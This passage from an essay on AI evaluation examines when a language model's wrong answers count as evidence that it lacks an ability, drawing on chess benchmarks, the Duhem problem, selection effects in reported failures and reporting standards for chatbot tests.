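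The critic also needs another explanation for the successes. The tutor's explanation was memorised answers, and the tutor could test it by looking for reused questions. Developers usually keep their training data secret, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, so outsiders can rarely show that an LLM had already seen a question. Writing new questions helps, but changing the names in an old puzzle may not make it new, and it's unclear how different a question has to be.

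### Competence, performance and a missed putt

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in the 1960s. As Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Chomsky held that speakers follow unconscious grammatical rules. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows those rules. Some people have since used the distinction to dismiss language models, arguing that the models capture only how people use language, not the knowledge underlying it.

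Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think the distinction between competence and performance should apply to LLMs as well as people. Citing the psychologist Chaz Firestone, they start from a common definition of competence as internal knowledge and performance as observable behaviour. Since "knowledge" might seem to assume that LLMs resemble people, they redefine competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Researchers who study LLMs, they argue, look for success without competence far more often than for failure despite it. They accept that failure sometimes shows a lack of competence but object to the assumption that it always does.

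The philosopher J. L. Austin described a failure that doesn't require an obstacle. In his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans", a golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. Austin meant that the golfer could have holed it in exactly the conditions he faced, not that he would have done so in better ones. He added that further attempts might confirm this.

An LLM can give a wrong answer by chance, because the program usually draws each token partly at random from the likelier ones. If a network gives legal moves in a game 97% of the probability, it will still produce an illegal move about three times in a hundred, even though the network hasn't malfunctioned. But if a third of its moves are illegal, chance is no longer an excuse, and the failures count against the claim that it can play legally.

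### The Duhem problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they have to add assumptions about their instruments and the conditions of the experiment. Let H be the hypothesis that a model keeps track of the chessboard. It predicts a legal move only with some help:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → legal move

Here A₁ is the assumption that the model reads the notation correctly, A₂ that it applies the rules for each piece, and A₃ that it has enough computation to do this before it answers. If the move is illegal, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the move alone.

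An experimenter can often find out why an answer was wrong by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave LLMs chess positions in FEN, a standard one-line notation, and asked which piece stood on a certain square and where it could legally move. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, named the piece correctly 98.0% of the time, and its lists of moves were 89.3% accurate. When it had to choose a move itself, only 71.6% of its choices were legal.

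A₁ therefore looks fairly safe for GPT-4.1. A move can depend on several squares, so misreading the board may still explain some illegal moves, but probably not all. The gap between 89.3% and 71.6% suggests that GPT-4.1 can often work out a piece's moves when asked about that piece, but then fails to do so when it plays. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the questions about pieces were trick questions about empty squares.

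### Task demands

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in LLMs. The most familiar is a demand the task makes beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Their main example is a 2024 experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank, who showed models pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked for the number of the better one. Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question, and the models often did better on this measure. So a model can be sensitive to grammar and still do badly when asked to judge it.

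Millière and Rathkopf accept this as an excuse because giving verdicts is different from following the rules. For example, a person can speak a language well without being able to explain its grammar. But this excuse would be a poor reply to Marcus, who requires knowledge that a system can retrieve directly.

Task demands can also make a comparison with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models at nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, LLMs did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught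 the models something on the spot, as the training may have done for the people.

It isn't always obvious which of a task's demands are auxiliary to the ability being tested. In one kind of letter puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that LLMs got worse at such puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that LLMs lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, which LLMs do badly unless they can run a program to help. This is plausible, but it defends LLMs' ability to reason by analogy by conceding that they are weak at counting.

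These experiments all date from 2024 or earlier and involve older models. In the newer *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had LLMs play against an opponent that picked its moves at random. On each turn, a menu let the model look at the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. A model scored 100 if it won every game and 50 if it won and lost equally often. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 73.3 with this menu, and 96.7 when the researchers put the board and the list in the prompt so that it only had to move. The same change raised Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7 to 71.7. Each score comes from only 30 games, but the jump for o4-mini is large enough to suggest that many of its poor results came from trouble with the menu rather than with chess.

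The menu doesn't explain all of the poor results. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, never lost a game through a procedural failure, yet it won only 3.3% of its games and drew 90% against an opponent that played without any goal.

### Limits on computation and interference

An LLM does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work from 2024 showing that networks of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer immediately. Writing out the steps avoids this limit, because the network can read the earlier steps as it produces the next one.

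Geiping and colleagues showed the effect in 2025 with an LLM that can repeat an internal calculation more or fewer times before it produces a word. In one test, the model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The question and the network's weights stayed the same.

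More computation also improves chess play. Kolasani and colleagues ran o4-mini at two reasoning settings, and its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves at the lower setting to 4.2% at the higher one. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. But a lack of computation may not explain illegal moves. Liu and colleagues tested four models that had not been trained to reason, both with and without permission to reason before moving. Permission raised the share of legal moves for one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 56.3% to 63.7%. The share fell for the other three, including GPT-4.1 (from 74.0% to 71.6%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 75.2% to 68.4%). The reasoning was optional, so the models may not have used it much, but these results don't support the idea that they needed only more computation.

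Interference, the remaining factor on Millière and Rathkopf's list, occurs when a network has learned a sound method but something else in the network disrupts it. Their evidence comes from small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Nanda and colleagues found in 2022 that one such network had already learned a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. Its results improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. The content-specific representations that Studdiford and Lupyan found in current LLMs may similarly interfere with the abstract ones.

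For anyone who requires a world model to affect the system's answers, interference can excuse a wrong answer only if the network follows the sound method most of the time.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

LLMs used to answer "two" so often when asked how many r's are in "strawberry" that the question became a standing joke. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". It has to have learned from other text that these contain one, zero and two r's, and then add the numbers to get three. They consider the mistake closer to a perception problem than a reasoning problem. Kreinin also forgives such mistakes, and compared laughing at them to mocking somebody's intelligence because of a speech impediment.

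If this excuse is right, a model should count correctly after first writing the word as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, because each letter then normally gets its own token. A commenter on Kreinin's essay objected that LLMs often split up "blueberry" this way and still get the number of b's wrong. The commenter added that a model that can spell a word must have access to its letters.

The point about spelling is weak, because a model can learn the spelling of "berry" as a fact, much as a person can memorise the spelling of a word in a language they don't read. The point about miscounting is much stronger, because tokens can't explain a mistake that the model makes when the letters are already written out separately.

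Two other explanations remain. The model may be bad at counting, in which case it should also miscount the apples in a long list of fruit. Or it may answer without using the letters it has just written, and give whichever number it associates with the question. In that case it should do better if the user tells it to number each b as it goes, and better still with an invented word that no one has asked about. If counting is the problem, the mistake is evidence of a missing ability after all, but in counting rather than spelling.

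The commenter didn't name the models or say how often they failed, so the objection shows what might happen but not how common it is. The Spectator reported in August 2025 that current models answered the "strawberry" question correctly. But the question is so famous that developers may have trained their models on it, so a correct answer means less than one about an obscure word would.

### People's mistakes

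People sometimes give a wrong answer despite knowing better. In a well-known example from psychology, the Moses illusion, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Early and small LLMs often gave the same answer, according to Grzankowski and colleagues. In both cases, a familiar question seems to bring up a familiar answer before the details are checked.

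Grzankowski and colleagues give the same explanation for a mistake that few people would make. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, LLMs still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was a man. A user could check whether the explanation is right by asking the model who died. If the model names the mother, it read the riddle correctly but gave the learned answer anyway.

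We excuse people for the Moses mistake because they can answer "Noah" when asked who built the ark. The parallel shows that such a mistake is compatible with knowing the right answer, but not that an LLM knows it. Testing that requires asking the LLM the equivalent question.

Illegal chess moves are a harder comparison. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) includes a summary by Claude, Anthropic's LLM, of results from a chess benchmark called ChessBench. According to the summary, competent people virtually never make illegal moves, but it includes no measurement of people. The laws of the international chess federation penalize an illegal move and normally award the game to the opponent after a second one, which suggests that players do sometimes make them. The amateur who put his own rate at about two moves in a thousand was probably not unusual.

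But GPT-4.1 played illegal moves in more than a quarter of positions, far more often than an amateur who can see the board. Human error can excuse an occasional slip by an LLM, but not a rate a hundred times higher. The conditions may explain part of the difference, because an LLM that receives only a list of moves is playing blindfold, and most amateurs would soon lose track of the pieces if they played that way.

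### When an excuse is legitimate

Kreinin anticipated the comparison with people. He granted that a programmer may analyse algorithms well in a job interview and badly at work, but argued that the same programmer would analyse them correctly for a million-dollar bonus. He wrote that the machine "can't complain that it wasn't incentivized to perform", since $200 billion was going into LLM hardware in a single year.

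That rules out lack of effort as an excuse, but not the other excuses, because buying more hardware doesn't change how software splits up a word or what a confusing prompt requires. Kreinin also credits the programmer with the ability because the programmer would succeed once a bonus removed the obstacle, a lack of motivation. Defenders of LLMs propose the same kind of test, yet Kreinin gave less credit to the LLM that could explain Krita's blending modes after a change of prompt.

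Kreinin's argument is stronger if the question is whether to rely on an LLM. A wrong answer does users the same damage whether it comes from tokenization or a lack of knowledge, and an ability they can't bring out doesn't help them.

Critics' more serious worry is that an inventive defender can explain away any failure. Astronomers have had this problem too. In the 1840s Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet that came to be called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit.

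Le Verrier was entitled to propose both planets because astronomers could test each proposal by looking where he predicted. Vulcan became a bad excuse once they had looked and found nothing. An excuse for an LLM should likewise predict something we couldn't already infer from the original failure, usually that the model will succeed once somebody removes the obstacle. Removing the obstacle mustn't also give away the answer. To check this, an experimenter can give the same help to a system that plainly lacks the ability. If that system also succeeds, the LLM's success is no evidence of the ability.

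Early LLM chess is a case where blaming failures on the prompt turned out to be partly right. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* recalls the many funny videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves, but argues that with the right prompt it could play at a rating of around 1000, roughly a beginner's level. A later note on the post adds that a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, consistently plays legal moves at the level of a good club player when prompted correctly. Nicholas Carlini, who describes himself as a very casual player, found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a full game against him without a few illegal moves.

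The success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct shows that a program trained on text can play legal chess. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had the same ability but failed to show it, because GPT-4 is a different model. Anyone who attributes GPT-4's illegal moves to something other than a missing ability has to predict what GPT-4 itself will do in better conditions.

### The list of legal moves

Telling Claude Opus which moves were legal raised its share of legal moves on ChessBench from 8% to 73%, according to a summary that jonathan published. These second-hand figures need caution. The summary doesn't give the version of Claude Opus or the number of positions, and the 8% fits badly with its results for Claude Fable 5, which imply that at least 76% of that model's moves were legal. Claude also wrote the summary after first disputing jonathan's claim about LLMs and chess, and after he had pushed back several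 times. A longer version, *ChessBench* (2026), presents the comparison as decisive proof that LLMs lack an adequate model of the board, but concedes that they may have trouble working out which moves are legal rather than keeping track of the pieces.

Liu and colleagues published a much better documented comparison in *ChessArena*, using 1,000 positions. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of moves that were legal. The last gives the percentage of moves chosen with the list that a strong chess engine ranked among the three best.

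| Player | Moves of the game only | Position shown | Position and list | Top-three move, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 9.8 | 96.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.6 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 32.7 |
| o3 | 86.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 58.7 |
| Random player | – | – | 100.0 | 14.8 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved far more when given a list of legal moves than Claude Opus reportedly did. But the random player scored 100% with the same list. Copying a move from the list takes no knowledge of the board or the rules, so the improvement isn't evidence that Qwen3-8B had either. Its choices from the list were also slightly worse than random ones. If the claim is that a model knows which moves are legal, the list gives it the answer it was supposed to work out.

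The list tells us more about models that don't depend on it. o3 played 98.0% legal moves without it, and found a top-three move slightly more often without the list (62.0%) than with it. GPT-4.1 did depend on it, but it chose top-three moves nearly twice as often as the random player, so it brought some knowledge of chess to the choice. Kolasani and colleagues also found that models differ. When they took away the option of asking for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3 to 36.7, and o4-mini's fell only from 95.0 to 86.7, which could be chance over 30 games. (These starting scores are for games with the board in FEN; against the ordinary version of the test, o4-mini's score actually went up.)

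Training can also improve a model, but the improvement doesn't show what the model could do before. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two small LLMs trained to play chess made no meaningful progress when the prompt left out the legal moves. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked chess knowledge to begin with. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess conversations, recorded games and feedback from a chess engine. When it wasn't given the list, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. This is good evidence that a small LLM can learn to play mostly legal moves, but not that the original Qwen3-8B could already do so.

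A model shown the position gets less help than one given the list of legal moves, because it still has to work out those moves itself. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 44.6% to 82.5% when it could see the position, and Liu and colleagues observed that without it the model struggled to reconstruct the board in long games. GPT-4.1 did not improve when shown the position. Without it, the model mostly continued from the last move, apparently guessing.

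DeepSeek-R1's improvement when shown the position is a good reason not to count some of its illegal moves against the claim that it knows the rules of chess. It doesn't support the claim that the model keeps track of the pieces, because seeing the position removes the need to do that. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle therefore has to say which ability they are defending, and then choose a form of help that still requires the model to use that ability.

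## How hunting for failures changes their weight as evidence

Even if a critic has ruled out every obstacle and a model's wrong answer really does come from a missing ability, that answer alone doesn't show how often the model gives others like it, because the critic chose which answer to show. This was libraryofbabel's complaint about Kreinin, who replied that he wasn't collecting failures for their own sake and wanted to explain why he gets "pretty bad output from LLMs much of the time". A handful of chosen examples can illustrate that claim about frequency but can't establish it.

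### Searching, reporting and generalising

People who accuse a critic of cherry-picking often conflate three practices. A critic may search for failures by asking questions that the model is likely to get wrong, as Kreinin did when he played weak chess moves. A critic may publish the failures and omit the other cases tested, which is cherry-picking in the strict sense. And a critic may conclude from the published failures that the model usually fails or lacks some ability altogether.

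Balogh and Jelasity searched hard for failures, using programs built to push chess models into predicting invalid moves. They weren't cherry-picking, because they described the search. A user who never looks for failures can still cherry-pick by posting one ridiculous answer and leaving out 500 good ones.

A crowd can also select for failures without anyone intending it. If a million people each ask a chatbot a question once, and it gets that question wrong once in 10,000 attempts, about 100 of them will see the wrong answer, and other people will share their screenshots. The screenshots are all authentic, but someone who sees only these will think the failure is typical.

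### Total evidence and the rule of selection

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the requirement of total evidence. In his inductive logic, the probability of a hypothesis H depends on the evidence E and is written P(H | E). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the requirement is that a person should bet according to the probability of H given all the relevant evidence available at the time. Carnap placed this requirement in the methodology of induction, which concerns how people apply the logic. A person can therefore correctly calculate how probable it is that a model can't play chess given one illegal move, but it is a mistake to rely on the answer while also knowing about 400 legal moves.

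Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes a hypothesis's overall support, its probability given all the evidence, from the incremental support it gets when a piece of evidence raises that probability. An illegal move can incrementally support the hypothesis that a model has lost track of the board while the hypothesis's overall support stays low.

Kreinin wrote that a person who gave the LLM's answer about Krita would get zero points for that question on a test, and he saw no reason to grade the LLM more leniently. A zero is fair for that one question. But examiners choose their questions before they see the answers and then grade all of them, and a student who gets one zero in 200 questions has done very well.

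The total evidence also includes how the example reached the reader. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, landing on its favoured side two times in three. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How probable it is that the coin favours heads depends on why the speaker mentioned those flips:

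- If the speaker had decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9, each head doubles the odds. They become 8 to 1, and the probability is about 89%.
- If the speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are 16 to 1 the other way, and the probability is about 6%.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1, and the probability is about 59%.

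*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) uses the same coin example and stipulates that the speaker never says anything literally false. An honest critic can therefore badly mislead readers who guess wrong about the rule the critic uses to choose what to report. The right conclusion also depends on such a rule in the Monty Hall problem, Yudkowsky's other example. A game-show host opens one of three doors and reveals an empty room. Contestants who have picked another door should switch if the host always opens a door to an empty room, but should stay put if the host opens a door only when they have already picked the one with the money.

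### A critic who asks 200 questions

Suppose a reader considers two hypotheses about a model equally likely. The model gets 1% of questions wrong under hypothesis A and 30% under hypothesis B. It is then asked one question, drawn at random, and gets it wrong. That error is 30 times as probable under B as under A, so the reader's confidence in B should rise from 50% to about 97% (30 ÷ 31).

Now suppose a critic tries 200 questions and publishes one failure if there are any. The reader learns only that the critic found at least one. Under A, with a 1% failure rate, the probability of that is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Under B, with a 30% failure rate, it is 1 − 0.7²⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1. The reader's confidence in B should therefore rise from 50% to only about 54%, even if the published answer is identical to the one from the random draw.

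How much the search weakens the evidence depends on how long it was:

| Questions tried | Chance of a failure to publish, under A | Under B | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 17 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 10 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.2 to 1 |

Even allowing for cherry-picking, Kreinin's failures keep a good deal of their weight as evidence if he found each one within five or ten questions, but almost none if he found them among hundreds of sensible answers. He didn't say which was the case, and libraryofbabel didn't know either.

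The critic could settle the matter by giving the number of failures. Suppose the critic reports 3 in 200. Hypothesis A predicts about 2 and hypothesis B about 60, and the odds in favour of A are

(0.01 ÷ 0.30)³ × (0.99 ÷ 0.70)¹⁹⁷ ≈ 10²⁵ to 1.

Three failures reported with the total number of questions asked can therefore count in a model's favour, even if one failure reported without that total seemed to count against it. A critic who stops at the first failure can also help readers by reporting how many questions it took. A first failure within ten questions favours B, and a later one favours A.

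Kreinin complained that nobody keeps score, but keeping score is easy when the difference is this large. A user could write down the next ten questions before asking them and mark every answer. Ten correct answers have a probability of 0.90 under A and 0.03 under B, so they favour A by about 32 to 1, slightly more than one random failure favours B.

A picked failure can even count in a model's favour. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, on Gwern.net, models arguments as data points and shows that the valid inference changes once a reader allows for the points that somebody has held back. If critics publish the worst answer they have, a mild mistake suggests that they found nothing worse. Kreinin's complaint that LLMs prove 2 + 2 = 4 in the wrong way describes a mild mistake, but this reasoning doesn't apply to it because he published worse failures in the same essay.

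### What the calculation assumes

These figures treat the questions as independent and give every question the same chance of an error. Neither is quite true of real models.

Errors come in clusters, so a long search among near-duplicate questions weakens the evidence less than the number of questions suggests. Suppose the 200 questions form ten groups of 20, and each group tests a single fact, so the model gets all 20 right or all 20 wrong. The critic has then made only ten independent attempts, and a published failure favours B by 10 to 1 instead of 1.2 to 1.

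Error rates also vary with the question, and a skilled critic picks questions that models often get wrong. Suppose the critic asks only trick questions, and a better model fails 50% of them while a worse one fails 60%. Even a failure on a randomly chosen trick question then favours the worse model by only 1.2 to 1. On the other hand, if a determined critic finds very few failures, that is better evidence for a model than the same score on ordinary questions.

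The calculation also includes only two possible error rates, though three failures in 200 are consistent with any rate from roughly 0.3% to 4%. A low error rate doesn't show that a model has a world model, since a model without one might have an error rate of 1% on questions that closely resemble its training text.

### What a hunted failure can still show

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* describes evidence selected to support or oppose a hypothesis as possibly very misleading but still useful with care. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the other side's best evidence has no reason to suppose that more of it is hidden. Engineers who use LLMs every day know of plenty of successes, so they have to add Kreinin's blending example to what they know. A newcomer who has read only Kreinin should assume that he also saw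 good answers and didn't print them.

A failure found by deliberate search still refutes a universal claim, however long the search took. A critic who suspects where a weakness lies may also find it in an afternoon, even if it shows up only once in 10,000 ordinary questions and a random sample would take a long time to reveal it. Researchers sometimes ask writers to question a model and reward them for questions that it gets wrong. A test made up of these questions can be useful, but Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why its scores are a poor measure of ability. The model that the writers were trying to fool scores zero because the test includes only questions it got wrong, and similar models will do badly however able they are. Since people disagree about many questions of language, it's even possible to build such a test on which a careful person would score 0%.

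Bowman, a researcher at New York University, found that later papers often left this background out. One paper cited results from such a test to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The models may well have missed negation in those examples. But the test's writers had kept the examples because a model got them wrong, so the scores can't show how often models miss negation elsewhere.

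The content of a failure can matter more than its frequency. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Intel estimated that this would affect about one in 9 billion random divisions. But the chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 every time it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, and the error revealed that entries were missing from a table the chip used for division.

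LLM failures rarely point to a cause so directly, but some are hard to reconcile with the ability in question. One example is the answer that blending isn't associative and that caching solves the problem. Suppose a model that understood associativity would say something like this once in 100,000 questions, and a model that didn't would say it once in 100. Then even after a search of 200 questions, finding one such answer favours a lack of understanding by more than 400 to 1. The dispute depends on the first rate, so a critic who relies on the absurdity of an answer has to argue that a competent system would almost never give it. A leading question, like the one Kreinin admitted to asking, makes that harder to argue.

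Grzankowski and colleagues similarly think an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that a model otherwise seems to have. But they think even people inclined to credit LLMs with minds should accept a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors as strong evidence that a model lacks a mind.

### Retesting the Krita question

A Hacker News reader got a reasonable answer to the Krita question from ChatGPT and suspected Kreinin of using old models, bad models or deliberately poor prompts. Kreinin replied that LLMs are too verbose for him to list full conversations, and that since "nothing ever reproduces", any failure can look abnormally bad. He compared the reaction to the software industry's habit of shipping bugs because they are supposedly too rare to matter, but said AI systems fail far more often.

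The retest shows less than the reader thought. Kreinin paraphrased the LLM's answer and didn't say which version of the LLM gave it, so the reader may have used a different prompt on a different system. Even on the same system, one failure and one success are compatible with almost any error rate. Twenty correct answers in a row would only make it likely that the error rate is below about 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300.

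Kreinin's reply is not much better. If a failure never recurs, it may have come from an unlucky draw among the possible next tokens, so it reveals little about what the model can do. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of erring on any question, while another always gets the same 1% of questions wrong. A critic who retries a failed question will almost certainly get a correct answer from the first model, but will get an error every time from the second. Critics can tell the two apart only by repeating the same prompt, and only the second model has a gap in its knowledge that they could describe.

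"Nothing ever reproduces" was also too pessimistic about Kreinin's own examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got the blending question wrong. His chess experiment had reproduced too, since the later model lost track of the board one move earlier than the first. He encouraged readers to try the chess experiment themselves, and thought it much more likely to reproduce in the near future than his other examples.

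Developers can train their next model on the answer to a published failure. Kreinin complained that LLMs memorise answers to specific questions so easily that "the vendor can celebrate the new bar having been cleared". A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a rich enough company could crawl the web for people's tests of AI and have staff solve them by hand. Neither had evidence that a company had done this with any of Kreinin's questions. But the possibility makes a correct answer to a published question, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", weaker evidence that a model has a world model, and a wrong answer stronger evidence that it lacks one.

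Chess is harder to patch this way, because a few unusual moves lead to a position nobody has published. A developer could train a model to play chess generally, but then the model's legal moves in new positions would be evidence that it had learned something about the game.

Critics can misuse the suspicion that a developer patched a failure by using it to dismiss every later success. Kreinin observed that when a failure stops reproducing, an "LLM denialist" will blame a conspiracy, such as a hidden chess engine or a flood of similar questions added to the training data. A critic can avoid this by writing ten questions of the same kind, publishing one and keeping nine private. If a later model gets the published question right and fails the others, the developer has probably fixed only the example. If it gets all ten right, the critic should withdraw the complaint about that model.

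### Picked successes

Choosing the best answers distorts the evidence just as much as choosing the worst. Suppose a company gives a model 200 hard problems and publishes any correct solution. A model that solves 1% of such problems has about an 87% chance of solving at least one, and a model that solves 30% will almost certainly do so. A published solution is therefore almost no evidence of which model the company has. The Olympiad result is less open to this objection, because the contest's organisers choose the problems.

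A cherry-picked success proves that the model can produce such an answer at least once, if the answer is new and correct. How useful this is depends on how easily its answers can be checked. If software can verify proofs automatically, a system that finds one valid proof in 200 attempts may be very useful. The same success rate would be less useful in a chess game, where a player gets only one attempt at each move.

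One of the more informative anecdotes on Hacker News came from a user who had tried three hobby projects with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two went very well, and the third was a struggle that ended with a subtly wrong program. Three projects are a tiny sample, but the user seems to have reported all of them, whereas most enthusiasts and critics in the thread did not report all of theirs.

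Bowman's main complaint is about exaggerated failure, but he accepts that exaggerated success is also a serious problem, and probably a worse one in company publicity and the press than in research. He thinks a prominent 2018 paper, for example, severely overstated what a machine translation system could do when it claimed human parity.

### Failures of old and weak models

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. People often underclaim by citing an accurate report of a failure without mentioning how old the model was.

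His main example is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang. They took questions about short passages from a standard reading test, SQuAD, and used a simple algorithm to alter the examples so that they fooled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman thinks the work was valuable and lowered expectations that had been too high. The problem was that researchers later kept citing it as evidence about "current" systems. The scores below are out of 100, and the last two columns are for two versions of the altered test.

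| System | Year | Original test | Altered, version 1 | Altered, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on one altered test and from 50 to 23 on the other. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results to support the claim that current deep learning systems behave unpredictably on unfamiliar cases. The claim may have been true of the systems of 2020, but results from 2017 couldn't be evidence of that.

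Delays in research make the problem worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a large 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. Careful analysis takes time, so he doesn't blame the researchers much. But anyone who surveys such papers will compare the newest models' successes with older models' weaknesses, and may conclude that the successes are fake. The difference between models can be large; on one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance and a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

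Bowman adds that these errors can go uncorrected for years. Developers rerun tests that older models passed to show that each new model still passes them. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to rerun the tests that older models failed, so people can keep citing a failure long after it has stopped happening.

In the Hacker News thread, one commenter defended Kreinin for not naming versions, arguing that he was discussing a whole class of tools and that what ChatGPT did last Tuesday tells us little about their future. Another replied that this was like calling smartphone cameras inherently terrible because of bad photos, without saying which phones took them. The second commenter has the better argument, because the best available model is the one most likely to refute a claim that no LLM can do something. A failure by a weaker model hardly tests that claim.

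Kreinin repeated his chess game on a newer model before publishing, which is more than Bowman's rule of thumb requires. Under that rule, anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best current systems in its field, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

### What a report of a failure should include

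Bowman wrote his rule for research papers, and a report about a chatbot needs more detail. It should give the model's version and the date as well as its name, because companies change the system behind a name. It should also give the settings, including whether the model could reason at length or use tools. It should quote the full prompt and any earlier conversation, because a leading question can produce the mistake the critic expects. Finally, it should give the number of times the critic asked the question, the number of wrong answers, and how the critic chose the question.

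An adequate report of the Krita failure might read as follows, with invented figures. On 10 August 2025 the critic wrote 12 questions about computer graphics and asked one named model each question 20 times, in a new chat each time, with reasoning switched off. The model answered nine of the questions correctly on every attempt. The critic chose the Krita question for the essay because the model got it wrong most often, in 7 of 20 attempts. The full text of all 240 answers is on a separate page.

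The observed failure rate on the Krita question is about 35%, but the true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the critic picked the worst of 12 questions and its result may be partly bad luck. A reader who doubts the figure can run the same prompt another 20 times, and one who wants to argue that the model understands most of the subject can cite the nine questions without errors.

Few people will do all this for a blog post, and a critic who only wants to refute a universal claim doesn't need to. But Kreinin was explaining why his results are bad "much of the time", so reporting how many attempts he made and why he chose his examples was more important than finding a better example.

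## How a failure can refute an explanation of success without refuting the success

Kreinin conceded to libraryofbabel that failure can't disprove success, but he held that it can disprove a theory of how the success came about. He left the argument at that. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Somebody claims that a mechanism M produces a system's successes on a set of tasks S.
2. If M does produce them, and certain auxiliary assumptions hold, the system will also succeed on a variant V.
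3. The system fails on V.
4. So M doesn't produce the successes on S, or at least one of the assumptions is false.

If a model answered a hundred questions correctly on Monday and fails a new one on Tuesday, the hundred answers are still correct. The failure puts the claim about M in doubt because that claim, unlike the earlier answers, implied that the model would get the new question right. The "or" in the last step is another instance of the Duhem problem.

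### Adding with a table and adding by carrying

Suppose two programs correctly add any two whole numbers from 10 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table of 8,100 entries, one for every pair. The other uses the method children learn at school. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 85. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which program produced them.

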